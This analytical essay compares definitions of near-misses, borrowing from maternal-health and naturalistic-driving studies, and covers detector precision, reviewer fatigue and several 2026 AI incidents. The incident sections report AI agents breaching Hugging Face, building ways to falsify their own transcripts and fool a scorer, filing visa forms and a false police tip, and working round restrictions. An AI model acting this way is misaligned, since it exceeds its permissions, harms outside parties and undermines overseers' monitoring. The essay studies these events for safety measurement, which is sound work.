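Doctors can use figures like these to see what a stricter definition would leave out. In Brazil, requiring two markers would have cut the number of near-misses from 770 to 368 without missing a death.

The same change would have been a mistake in Zanzibar. For *Validity of WHO's near-miss approach in a high maternal mortality setting*, Herklots, van Acht and colleagues (2019) studied 26,842 women at the islands' main hospital. About 5% of those with a single marker died. The original definition worked well there, with a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of 99.0%. It missed four deaths, all of women who arrived close to death and had little diagnosis, treatment or record-keeping.

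The WHO near-miss criteria worked less well at a rural hospital in mainland Tanzania, where staff could not do most of the laboratory tests. *Applicability of the WHO Maternal Near Miss Criteria in a Low-Resource Setting* reports that the WHO criteria found 60 near-misses there, while a locally adapted version found 216. The WHO count was low partly because the criteria required five units of blood. The local version also added some diseases, so the two counts do not measure quite the same thing.

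Even this definition is a weaker guide to the causes of death. In Zanzibar, 81% of the women who died had heart or circulation failure, compared with 35% of the near-misses. Clotting and other blood problems were more common among the near-misses (59%) than among the women who died (27%). A hospital that studied only its near-misses could prepare well for bleeding but too little for the conditions that kill most often.

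Some of the markers also appear very shortly before the outcome they predict. In Brazil, 85% of the women who needed cardiopulmonary resuscitation died. A marker like that will look accurate, but it leaves little time to prevent the death. An AI developer could make the same mistake by choosing a warning sign that appears only seconds before the damage.

### What an agent's mistakes predict

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs in which AI agents wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a decision as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution.

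| | Mistake flagged | No decisive mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 (14%) | about 807 (32%) |
| Task failed | about 780 (31%) | 588 (23%) |

In the paper, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs with a flagged mistake, so about 70% of those runs failed, compared with about 42% of the others. A flagged mistake is therefore a useful but far from reliable warning of failure. In the 588 runs that failed without a decisive mistake, problems tended to build up gradually, so a definition based on a single bad step would miss them.

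Mistakes predicted failure much better for some tasks than for others. In software engineering, annotators found a mistake in 44% of the solved runs and 50% of the failed ones, so a mistake hardly helped to predict the result. For computer use, the figures were 23% and 57%. The researchers attribute the difference to software tests, which let an agent detect errors and give it a chance to recover. A near-miss rate could therefore mean something different for a coding agent than for an agent that operates a computer.

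All of this concerns task completion, not harm. In a separate safety audit, an AI judge found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. The annotators had marked 54% of these actions as correct steps, presumably because they were looking for errors that hurt the task. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment. Counting annotated mistakes would miss many of these unsafe actions, just as lost restrictions in MasDrift poorly predicted forbidden actions.

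### Testing an AI near-miss measure against real harm

Rahman and colleagues compared mistakes with benchmark results, and the studies of skipped checks and lost restrictions used simulated customers and offices. None of these studies tested a near-miss measure against harm to real users, whereas the maternal studies tested theirs against deaths.

To run such a test, a company would have to settle its definition of a near-miss before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise, it could keep adjusting the definition until it fitted them. People who had not seen the near-miss count would then need to record the harm, using evidence such as lost files, wrong payments and security breaches. The company would also need the number of tasks each agent performed, to turn both counts into rates. It could then check whether the agents or customers with the highest near-miss rates in one quarter had the highest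 rates of harm in the next.

Testing whether closeness predicts harm would take a lot of data. If one task in 100,000 does real harm, a developer would need about three million tasks to see 30 harmful ones. Developers also replace their models often, and they would have to repeat the test each time because a measure that works for one model may fail for its successor.

A measure of closeness can also look useless if engineers fix every weakness that a near-miss reveals, because the harm then never follows. One way to avoid this problem is to apply the definition to transcripts from before anyone was counting near-misses and compare the results with the harm that followed.

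Testing for shared causes would take far fewer cases. When an agent does harm, investigators could look for the same fault in earlier runs that ended well. If an agent wrongly refunds a ticket because it never checked the booking date, they would look for earlier refunds that were correct even though the agent skipped the same check. Ten such investigations could show a company whether its near-miss definition would have caught each fault before it did harm, though they would not let the company forecast future harm.

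## How many false alarms is a detected precursor worth?

Even a measure that predicts harm is of little use if people have to look through thousands of harmless events to find one real near-miss. The five views differ in how much of this work they create. The closeness view lets a computer flag every small gap, but someone then has to sort through the results. The work under the safeguard view depends on the detector, and one of the policy checkers that Rabinovich and colleagues tried had a precision of only 0.41. The judgement view produces few false alarms because a person has to decide that an event counts, but most events are never reviewed.

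### What the 100-Car triggers found

The 100-Car study used about 20 triggers to choose which clips people would watch. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (Sudweeks, 2015) reports that these triggers went off more than 120,000 times, and the detailed counts add up to nearly 144,000. About 11,500 of the alarms were valid, or about 8% of the larger total, and they led reviewers to the study's 9,123 crashes, near-crashes and critical incidents.

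The triggers varied enormously.

| Trigger | Alarms | Valid alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | 11,612 | 3,675 | 32% |
| Forward time-to-collision (TTC) | 30,907 | 5,371 | 17% |
| Yaw rate | 86,299 | 1,651 | 2% |
| "Side blinker" | 3,848 | 3 | 0.1% |

The yaw rate trigger was meant to catch sudden swerves by tracking how fast a car's heading changes. Dropping it would have removed 60% of all alarms, but the study would also have lost about 1,560 events, the 17% in which no other trigger went off. Dropping the "side blinker" trigger would have lost at most three events.

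A single vehicle caused about 65,000 of the yaw alarms, probably through a hardware or data fault. Excluding it would have cut the total number of alarms by 45% and, if few of its alarms were valid, raised the yaw trigger's precision from 2% to nearly 8%. A safety team should check where its alarms come from before it changes a threshold.

Sudweeks then trained a program to separate valid yaw alarms from invalid ones by the shape of the steering movement. He tested it on 10,950 alarms, after excluding the vehicles that produced the most. The program removed 42% of the invalid alarms, which would have spared reviewers about 4,300 clips. But it kept only 81% of the near-crashes (83% in the report's detailed results) and lost about 17% of the critical incidents. Precision rose only from 5.7% to about 8%.

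### The events nobody reviewed

Nobody knows the true recall of any of these triggers, because reviewers watched only the clips that a trigger flagged. The 81% is a share of the near-crashes that the yaw trigger found. If the trigger missed half of all swerves, the program's true recall would be about 40%.

The triggers appear to have missed many events. At least 70% of the events set off only one type of trigger, so adding another type would probably have found more. In the larger SHRP 2 study, reviewers looked at parts of about 7% of the trip files, and the researchers expected that many more near-crashes than crashes remained undetected.

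### False alarms when precursors are rare

Suppose a company runs an AI agent for a million sessions, and 100 of them contain a real precursor. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate (the share of harmless sessions it flags) of 1%. The detector would produce:

- 100 × 0.9 = 90 true flags
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false flags

Only one flag in 112 would be true, a precision of 0.9%. To get as many true flags as false ones, the company would need a false-positive rate of 90 ÷ 999,900, or about 0.009%.

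Better recall hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 100 precursors would still have a precision of only 1%. The base rate matters much more. If 10,000 of the million sessions contained a precursor, the original detector would produce 9,000 true flags and 9,900 false ones, for a precision of 48%.

Published results can look much better than a detector's performance in use, because test sets often contain a large share of bad runs. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to watch a team of agents and raise an alarm at the first mistake that decides whether the task fails. The model raised false alarms in 2.4% of safe runs and identified exactly the right step in 59.5% of unsafe ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model, the figures were 43.2% and 54.0%.

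Zhang and colleagues treat a detector as deployable if it raises false alarms in at most 20% of safe runs and finds the right step in at least 50% of unsafe ones. Those limits are reasonable for ordinary task failures, because if half of all runs fail, a detector at those limits would still be right more often than not. But if one run in 1,000 contains a dangerous precursor, the same detector would raise about 400 false alarms for each precursor it located correctly. At AgentForesight's own rates, there would be about 40 false alarms per precursor.

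### When a flag is worth reviewing

A low precision may still be worth paying for. Let *p* be the probability that an event is a real precursor, *V* the value of catching one and *c* the cost of reviewing an event. If someone reviews the event, the company pays *c* for certain and gains *V* with probability *p*. If nobody does, it pays nothing and gains nothing. A review is therefore worthwhile when:

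*p* × *V* > *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ *V*

Suppose a review costs $20 of an engineer's time (*c*) and catching a precursor is worth $10,000 (*V*). The cut-off is then 0.2%, so the company should accept up to 499 false alarms for each real precursor. In general, a detected precursor is worth (*V* ÷ *c*) − 1 false alarms. On these figures, the detector with a precision of 0.9% is well worth using, because reviewing its 10,089 flags would cost about $202,000 and the 90 precursors would be worth $900,000.

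The rule applies to each additional flag, since overall precision can stay above the cut-off even when the extra flags aren't worth reviewing. Suppose the company loosens the detector's threshold, which raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. Overall precision falls to 0.3%, still above the cut-off. But the looser threshold adds about 20,000 reviews, costing $400,000, to catch five more precursors worth $50,000.

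The same reasoning applies to the program that sorted yaw alarms. About 2.4% of the clips it discarded, or one in 42, showed a real event. Using the program makes sense only if an average lost event is worth less than the time it takes to watch 42 clips. That may be true of a mild critical incident, but probably not of a near-crash.

*V* is the hardest number to estimate. It depends on how likely the precursor is to lead to harm later, how bad the harm would be and how likely the company is to fix the problem. An event tree can help estimate the probability of harm. The first example of a fault is usually worth far more than the hundredth. If nobody acts on what reviewers find, *V* is zero and detecting the precursor doesn't justify even one false alarm.

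### Learning, alarms and legal reports

The best threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. If an alarm halts an agent, a false one costs the interrupted work as well as the review. Calling that extra cost *k*, the rule becomes:

*p* × *V* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *k*

Suppose catching a precursor is worth $10,000 in each of these cases.

| Use of the flag | Cost | Cut-off for *p* |
|---|---|---|
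| An engineer reads the transcript to learn from it | $20 | 0.2% |
| An alarm halts the agent | $20, plus $500 of lost work if the alarm is false | 5% |
| The company files a legal report | $5,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time | 50% |

A team that wants to learn from near-misses can use a low threshold, and it doesn't need to review every flag. If a fault appears in 200 sessions, reading ten may be enough to understand it. An alarm has to be right more often, although a low threshold still makes sense just before an agent does something irreversible.

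A company usually has time to investigate before it must file a legal report. California, for example, allows 15 days. An investigation moves *p* towards 0 or 1, so it makes sense to report confirmed events instead of raw flags. But the company pays for the report, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to other developers. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore set its cut-off too high. A penalty for failing to report can correct this, but if the penalty is too severe, companies will report everything.

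These differences help explain why the five views persist. A loose closeness threshold can give people plenty to learn from, but it would be a poor basis for a legal duty.

### Predicting failure without preventing it

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tried to rescue agents in the middle of a task by training a small model to predict whether an agent was going to fail. The model's AUROC was 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of rating a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 0.5. When the model predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or showed the agent a warning.

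The interventions often lowered success rates. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without interventions, but at best 38.5% of the time with them. An agent based on GLM-4.7 did about as well with interventions as without them, or up to four percentage points worse. Predictions were somewhat less accurate for MiniMax, but Vasudev and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the agents to how badly interruptions disrupted each one.

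They express the trade-off with three rates. Here *p* is the agent's normal failure rate, *r* is the share of failing tasks that interventions rescue, and *d* is the share of successful tasks that they spoil:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

Interventions therefore help only if *p* is greater than *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*). This is a version of the flagging rule, with rescued tasks as the benefit and spoiled tasks as the harm. For MiniMax, *d* was about 7.3 times *r*, so the threshold was a failure rate of about 88%, but its actual failure rate on the questions was 36%.

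The researchers suggest estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 tasks. In a simulation of household chores, one agent failed about 89% of the time in the pilot, with *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%. Its failure rate was above the 82% threshold, so interventions should have helped. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot correctly predicted an improvement, but it included very few successes from which to estimate *d*.

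The formula also gives equal weight to rescuing a task and spoiling one. That suits task completion but not safety, since a company might accept ten spoiled routine jobs to prevent one deletion of its customer records.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) questions what the high AUROC figures measure. In its example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90. Yet it uses no information about what the agent does, and it cannot identify which runs of either task will fail.

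Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall AUROC in the sets of runs they studied were between different tasks or different models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early detectors had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93. Predictions for some weaker models improved as the run went on, reaching 0.65 after 20 turns, but a later warning leaves less time to intervene.

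These results concern failed tasks, and dangerous actions may be easier or harder to predict. Still, they suggest that a detector of risky tasks can help a safety team choose which transcripts to read, even if it is no good for deciding which runs to stop.

### Reviewers who stop noticing

The flagging rule assumes that reviewers will recognise a real precursor when they see one. Sudweeks expected video reviewers to become less vigilant as they watched many harmless clips, but he had no measurements. For SHRP 2, Virginia Tech limited new reviewers to four hours a day, with a ten-minute break every hour.

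Better evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users to approve many of its commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, without letting the command run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

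Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session lasted. Real users may be more careful than the testers, who had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. The comparison also measured only recall, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Reviewer fatigue can make a more sensitive detector lead to fewer discoveries. Suppose a strict setting flags 60% of real precursors, and reviewers recognise 80% of those. A looser setting flags 90%, but it produces so many false alarms that reviewers recognise only 40% of the precursors it flags. Reviewers then discover 48% of all precursors with the strict setting and only 36% with the looser one, so the extra flags would do harm even if reviews were free.

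### Broad screening and strict review

One remedy is to search broadly with a quick method and then look more closely at whatever it flags. Anthropic's classifier does this with a fast filter that leans towards blocking and a slower check that reviews each action the filter flagged.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share of missed actions rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages could easily be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

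Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, those rates would give these results:

| | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged, out of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 85,000 | about 4,000 |
| False flags per true flag | about 910 | about 48 |

The strict check removes nearly 8,000 false alarms for every dangerous action it lets through. That is probably a good trade when each false alarm interrupts someone's work. To learn from near-misses, a company could log the actions that the filter flagged and the second stage cleared, and have someone read a sample.

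Few companies publish how many of their flags turn out to be real. The closest figures come from Anthropic's review of live sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval (about one in 16) and 2.4% of those in which a classifier approved actions (about one in 42). A model graded the sessions. The rest may not all have been false alarms, since some may have contained less serious harm.

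Anthropic presents the lower figure as evidence that the classifier prevents harm, and it may well be. But it also means reviewers had to read more flagged sessions to find each serious case. As a system becomes safer, serious cases become rarer, so the same detector becomes less precise.

A count of blocks is even less informative without a count of confirmed cases. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 25 checked actions would include a block even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

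### Tiers, repeats and context

Severity tiers let reviewers concentrate on the flags that matter most. A company might have someone examine the most serious flags the same day, read a sample of the middle tier each week and only count the rest, much as the FAA could have done with the encounters around Reagan National. But something has to grade each flag before a person sees it, and even experienced reviewers disagree about severity after watching the video. A serious event placed in the bottom tier might never be read, so reviewers should sample that tier too.

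Grouping repeats can save even more work. In the 100-Car study, one event could set off several triggers, so combining alarms close together in time would have avoided some duplicate reviews. Combining the faulty car's alarms would have replaced 65,000 reviews with one repair. But a group can hide a real event among false ones. Sudweeks excluded cars with 800 or more yaw alarms, which is reasonable for training a program, but a safety team that did the same would stop looking for swerves in those cars. Reviewers should read a few examples from each group and split the group if the examples differ.

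Thresholds can also vary with the setting. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends matching the strength of monitoring to the stakes, whether the agent's actions can be undone, and what its design allows it to do. The first two factors affect *V*, while more tools and a longer memory give an agent more ways to go wrong, which raises *p*. If a review costs $20, the cut-off is 0.02% when catching a deletion of customer records is worth $100,000, and 50% when catching a mistake in a draft biography is worth $40.

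Separate thresholds take more work to maintain, and each is based on fewer examples. They also make counts harder to compare, since a team whose agents handle bank transfers will report more near-misses than a team whose agents write biographies, even if the agents are equally careful. A company could reduce its workload by labelling a dangerous task as low-stakes, so someone outside the team should check the labels.

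### Auditing what nobody flagged

None of these remedies shows how many precursors the detector missed. To estimate that number, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions, and the sample must be large when precursors are rare.

In the example of a million sessions, the detector leaves 989,911 unflagged, and ten of them contain a precursor. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these at random will almost certainly find none. But as many as 0.3% of the unflagged sessions, or nearly 3,000, could still contain one, so the detector's recall could be as low as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least half of all precursors, reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged sessions, more than three times the number of flagged ones, and find no precursors.

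Reviewers can save time by reading more of the sessions that scored just below the detector's threshold. Suppose there are 50,000 such sessions, and reviewers read 5,000 of them at random and find two precursors. They read a tenth of the group, so the detector probably missed about 20 precursors in it. Reviewers should still read some low-scoring sessions, because the detector may give its lowest scores to failures that nobody anticipated.

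Reports from staff and customers are another way to check the detector's recall. If they report 20 precursors and the detector flagged 12 of them, its recall is about 60%. This estimate will be too high if people mostly report obvious cases, which a detector is also likely to find.

A company can measure its reviewers' recall separately from the detector's by mixing known examples into the flags, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If the detector flags 60% of precursors and reviewers recognise 80% of the known examples, the whole process finds about 48% of precursors. A company that confirmed 90 near-misses in a year could estimate that about 190 had occurred.

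## How the definitions classify AI incidents of 2026

In four incidents of 2026, AI agents under test acted on other organisations' real websites and servers. The five views classify most of these incidents differently. Only one clearly caused harm, and it shows how each view classifies an event that harmed somebody and could have harmed many more.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents' instructions allowed hacking, but as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED points out, nobody told them to break into another company's servers.

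The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

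The agents also studied how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and they built working prototypes of some of these techniques. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. KQED reports that this was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI then disclosed the breach and let the investigators work at its offices for six days in total. Redwood Research, a safety group that supplied one of the three investigators, says OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and those dates left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure.

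### Twenty visa applications

An Anthropic model used the public form on the US State Department's website to file one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 more in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a department official who said that staff processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any department systems.

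An Anthropic model filed incomplete visa applications on a US government site after practice environments failed to load, according to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an Anthropic incident on an unnamed government site in which the model was supposed to stop before submitting anything, so that was apparently the case here.

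Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds of unintended action: submitting sensitive forms, running commands on a server through a software flaw, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on a web tool. It does not name the agencies involved. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than intrusions it reported earlier that year.

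### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form, claiming it might have information about the case.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe the killer, so the tip did not point to anyone in particular.

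The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Fortune reports that the police first learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October and found it in the site's records that day. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

### Agents on Epoch AI's website

*AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October that involved an outside company, Trajectory Labs, during an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as people intend). The agents probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they did not access any private data.

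An alignment evaluation is supposed to bring out bad behaviour, so this one may have done its job. But Epoch AI's site was real and had real users, so the incident also seems to count as a near-miss.

### Harm done and larger harm avoided

The Hugging Face breach was a harm event, because the agents broke into a company's systems and its staff had to respond. It can be a near-miss only for a worse harm. Many developers download models from the platform, so an intruder with enough access could have altered files that other companies then ran. Doing so doesn't seem to have been part of the agents' goal, but that was luck and doesn't count as a safeguard.

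The attack also came close to a second kind of harm. If the agents had made large-scale use of what they learned about falsifying transcripts, investigators might never have worked out what happened. Even with the transcripts intact, investigators relied on an OpenAI model to help read them, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive.

The other three events did little harm beyond the time people spent tracing and reporting them. A White House task force called the visa applications and other form submissions "fraudulent" and told Anthropic to help "any harmed Americans", but did not identify any. Each event could have done more harm. The visa applications could have created a false record about a real person or wasted officials' time on invented applicants. In Philadelphia, detectives could have followed a false lead or questioned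 an innocent person. At Epoch AI, private data could have been exposed.

### Five definitions, four events

The first four verdicts in the table on the Hugging Face breach concern the larger harm that did not happen. The last row uses the AI Incident Database's rules, under which an event is a near harm only if it could readily have caused harm and something outside the AI system prevented it.

| View | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | False murder tip | Epoch AI's website |
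|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | No verdict: the agents were already inside, so there was no gap to measure | No verdict: nothing measures how far a form is from a visa | Possible: the filter's spam score could serve as a distance | No verdict: a failed exploit has no obvious distance from success |
| Emergency response | Yes: Hugging Face had to shut the intrusion down | No: nobody had to step in | No: a routine filter caught it | Only if someone had to block the agents |
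| Probability | Yes: hundreds of agents were attacking a widely used platform | Probably not: officials were unlikely to act on incomplete forms | Depends on the cut-off: one filter stood in the way | Probably: one successful exploit could have exposed private data |
| Safeguard | Yes: OpenAI's isolation of the agents failed | Yes: the model did not stop before submitting | Yes, as a gap: the instructions did not rule out forms | Yes: the test setup did not keep the agents from attacking a live site |
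| Judgement | Harm incident, so not a near harm | Doubtful: harm could not "readily" have followed | Near harm: a filter outside the AI system stopped it | Near harm if the site's defences stopped the agents |

Only the safeguard view includes all four events. This is weak evidence in its favour, because people had already found these events alarming enough to publish. A rule that flagged every session would also include all four. Checking whether the safeguard view is selective would require applying it to ordinary test runs too.

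The closeness view is the least useful here. An analyst could measure closeness by counting the steps that remained before harm, which would put the tip one filter away from the police, but this amounts to counting safeguards. The spam score is a better measure, since a tip that scored just above the filter's cut-off came closer to reaching detectives than one that scored far above it, though it would work only for this website.

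The emergency-response view leaves out both of Anthropic's cases, as it does distracted drivers, because nobody noticed the danger in time to respond. Nobody at Anthropic was about to stop the model when it filed the tip, and the police did not know there was anything to stop.

### Where the verdicts could change

Whether a safeguard failed in the case of the tip depends on whether a missing rule counts as a failed one. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and any destructive submission, but did not forbid the model from submitting ordinary forms. A program that compared the transcript with those rules might find no violation, but a person might decide that a false statement to murder investigators is destructive, or that any sensible tester would have forbidden it. The visa case is easier to classify because stopping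 before submission was apparently part of the task.

The probability verdict on the tip depends on figures that nobody has published. Nuclear analysts would take the sending of the tip as given and ask how often the filter lets such messages through. Suppose it misses one in five, and one in 50 of the vague tips that reach detectives does real damage to a case. The probability of harm is then:

0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4%

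The tip would be a near-miss with a cut-off of 0.1% but not 1%. The result would also change if the analyst varied what the page said. If the page had described a suspect, the same sentence would have placed someone of that description near the scene, giving detectives more reason to follow up the tip.

Whether the visa applications include a near-miss depends on whether the 20 are counted as separate events or as a single event. If each application had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing real trouble, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 2%. With a cut-off of 1%, an analyst would find no near-misses by assessing them separately, but would find one by grouping them. Grouping them is better because they seem to have had the same cause.

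Anthropic's own explanation is also a reason to take the visa applications more seriously than their effects suggest. According to Fortune, the company attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to get around an obstacle, the scorer. They came from another company and had instructions to hack, so the resemblance is loose. But if the two incidents do share a cause, the incomplete forms were a way to learn about it with little harm done.

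Other written criteria would change the judgement row. Under Wei and Heim's broad definition, all three events that did little harm would probably be near-misses, and under the OECD's they would be hazards. The American guidance of October 2026 might instead class all three as control incidents, one step beyond a near-miss, because it covers uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's implicit policies even if nobody is harmed. A reviewer would still have to decide whether a single spam message was a "significant" action.

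### How the law treated the Hugging Face breach

The breach did the most harm of the four, yet California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the governor's emergency services office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been seriously injured, and the damage was far below the level the law defines as catastrophic.

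A commentary from LawAI, which studies AI law, calls it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027, so in July the question mattered in practice only in California.

The best argument that OpenAI had to report rests on the rule about deception, the one part of California's definition that does not require harm. Agents that learn to falsify their transcripts are preparing to deceive the developer's monitoring. The rule exempts evaluations designed to elicit the deception, but ExploitGym was a test of hacking. However, METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and a prototype may not count as deception. The behaviour would also have to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of opinion. The reading adopted by California's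 officials was defensible, though probably not the only defensible one.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the authorities, although Fischer and Presta found it unclear whether the AI Act obliged it to.

OpenAI also disclosed the breach publicly without a legal order. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed. The request is some evidence that the threshold is too high, since companies seldom ask for more duties, though a company that expects new rules anyway may want to help write them.

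The federal government reacted more strongly to the less harmful events. After Anthropic reported its model's use of government websites, the White House task force declared that notifying victims and remedying such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not say in its statement what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The task force demanded immediate disclosure over twenty incomplete forms, whereas a break-in by hundreds of agents had fallen below a state's reporting threshold. The demand covers near-misses in principle, because it refers to "incidents" and does not require any particular harm.

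### How long each case took to find

The incidents also provide evidence about recall, because a company can't count a near-miss it hasn't noticed. The table includes an older intrusion by a Claude model, which Anthropic found only after searching for such cases.

| Event | When it happened | Who found it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July | Hugging Face, during the attack | Days |
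| False murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic, in late September | Ten weeks |
| First visa application | May | Anthropic, in late September | Four months |
| Other 19 applications | August | Anthropic, in late September | Up to two months |
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | Seven months |

Epoch AI's three events took place in October, and it had published its account by early December, so discovery and publication together took at most two months.

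Hugging Face had good reason to watch for intruders, but a form that a website quietly discards gives its recipient nothing to investigate. Only people with the transcript are likely to find it, which is a serious problem for any system that depends on reports from outsiders. The January intrusion shows that people may not discover even harmful incidents quickly. These delays are probably shorter than average, because the list leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

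Outsiders sometimes find AI activity that a developer has not disclosed. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports signs in the records of a public web-security service that AI agents used the service to widen their access to the internet. The stronger evidence begins on 6 March, four months before the Hugging Face breach, and includes three attempts to hack public data providers in May and June, one of which targeted an Australian government website.

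Cable and colleagues link at least some of this activity to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI. They published on 23 September, more than six months after the earliest activity they could identify. If the link is right, precursors to the July breach were in a public record for months. Finding them meant going through about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, which is much easier once people know what to look for.

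A reporting deadline would not have shortened these delays much. California's 15-day deadline starts when an incident is discovered. Anthropic discovered the false tip in late September and told the police and the State Department within about two weeks. Even if the law had applied to the tip, most of the 81 days before the police heard about it would have passed before the 15 days began.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

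Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss events by leaving out the transcripts that record them. After the Hugging Face breach became public, Anthropic looked for similar cases in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three and disclosed them on 30 July. But an AI agent that helped choose the transcripts had overlooked a set from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, and found the January intrusion in it.

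All four cases came from tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude had instructions saying that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A company that grouped events by cause would have had one fault to repair and good reason to check all of that partner's other tests first.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A quick scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. A person spending a minute on each transcript would need more than 75 years of full-time work to review all 9.2 million.

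The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search with only 50% recall would find all four about one time in 16. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, because Anthropic could design the search with them in mind.

Anthropic published those results on 9 September and discovered the form submissions later that month. The two findings are consistent, because Anthropic considers the form submissions much less severe and the wider search may not have included those transcripts. But a search for serious intrusions can easily miss a model filling in a form it shouldn't. The first visa application had been in Anthropic's records since May. If someone had read that transcript then, Anthropic would have had at least two months to fix the fault before the model filed the other 19.
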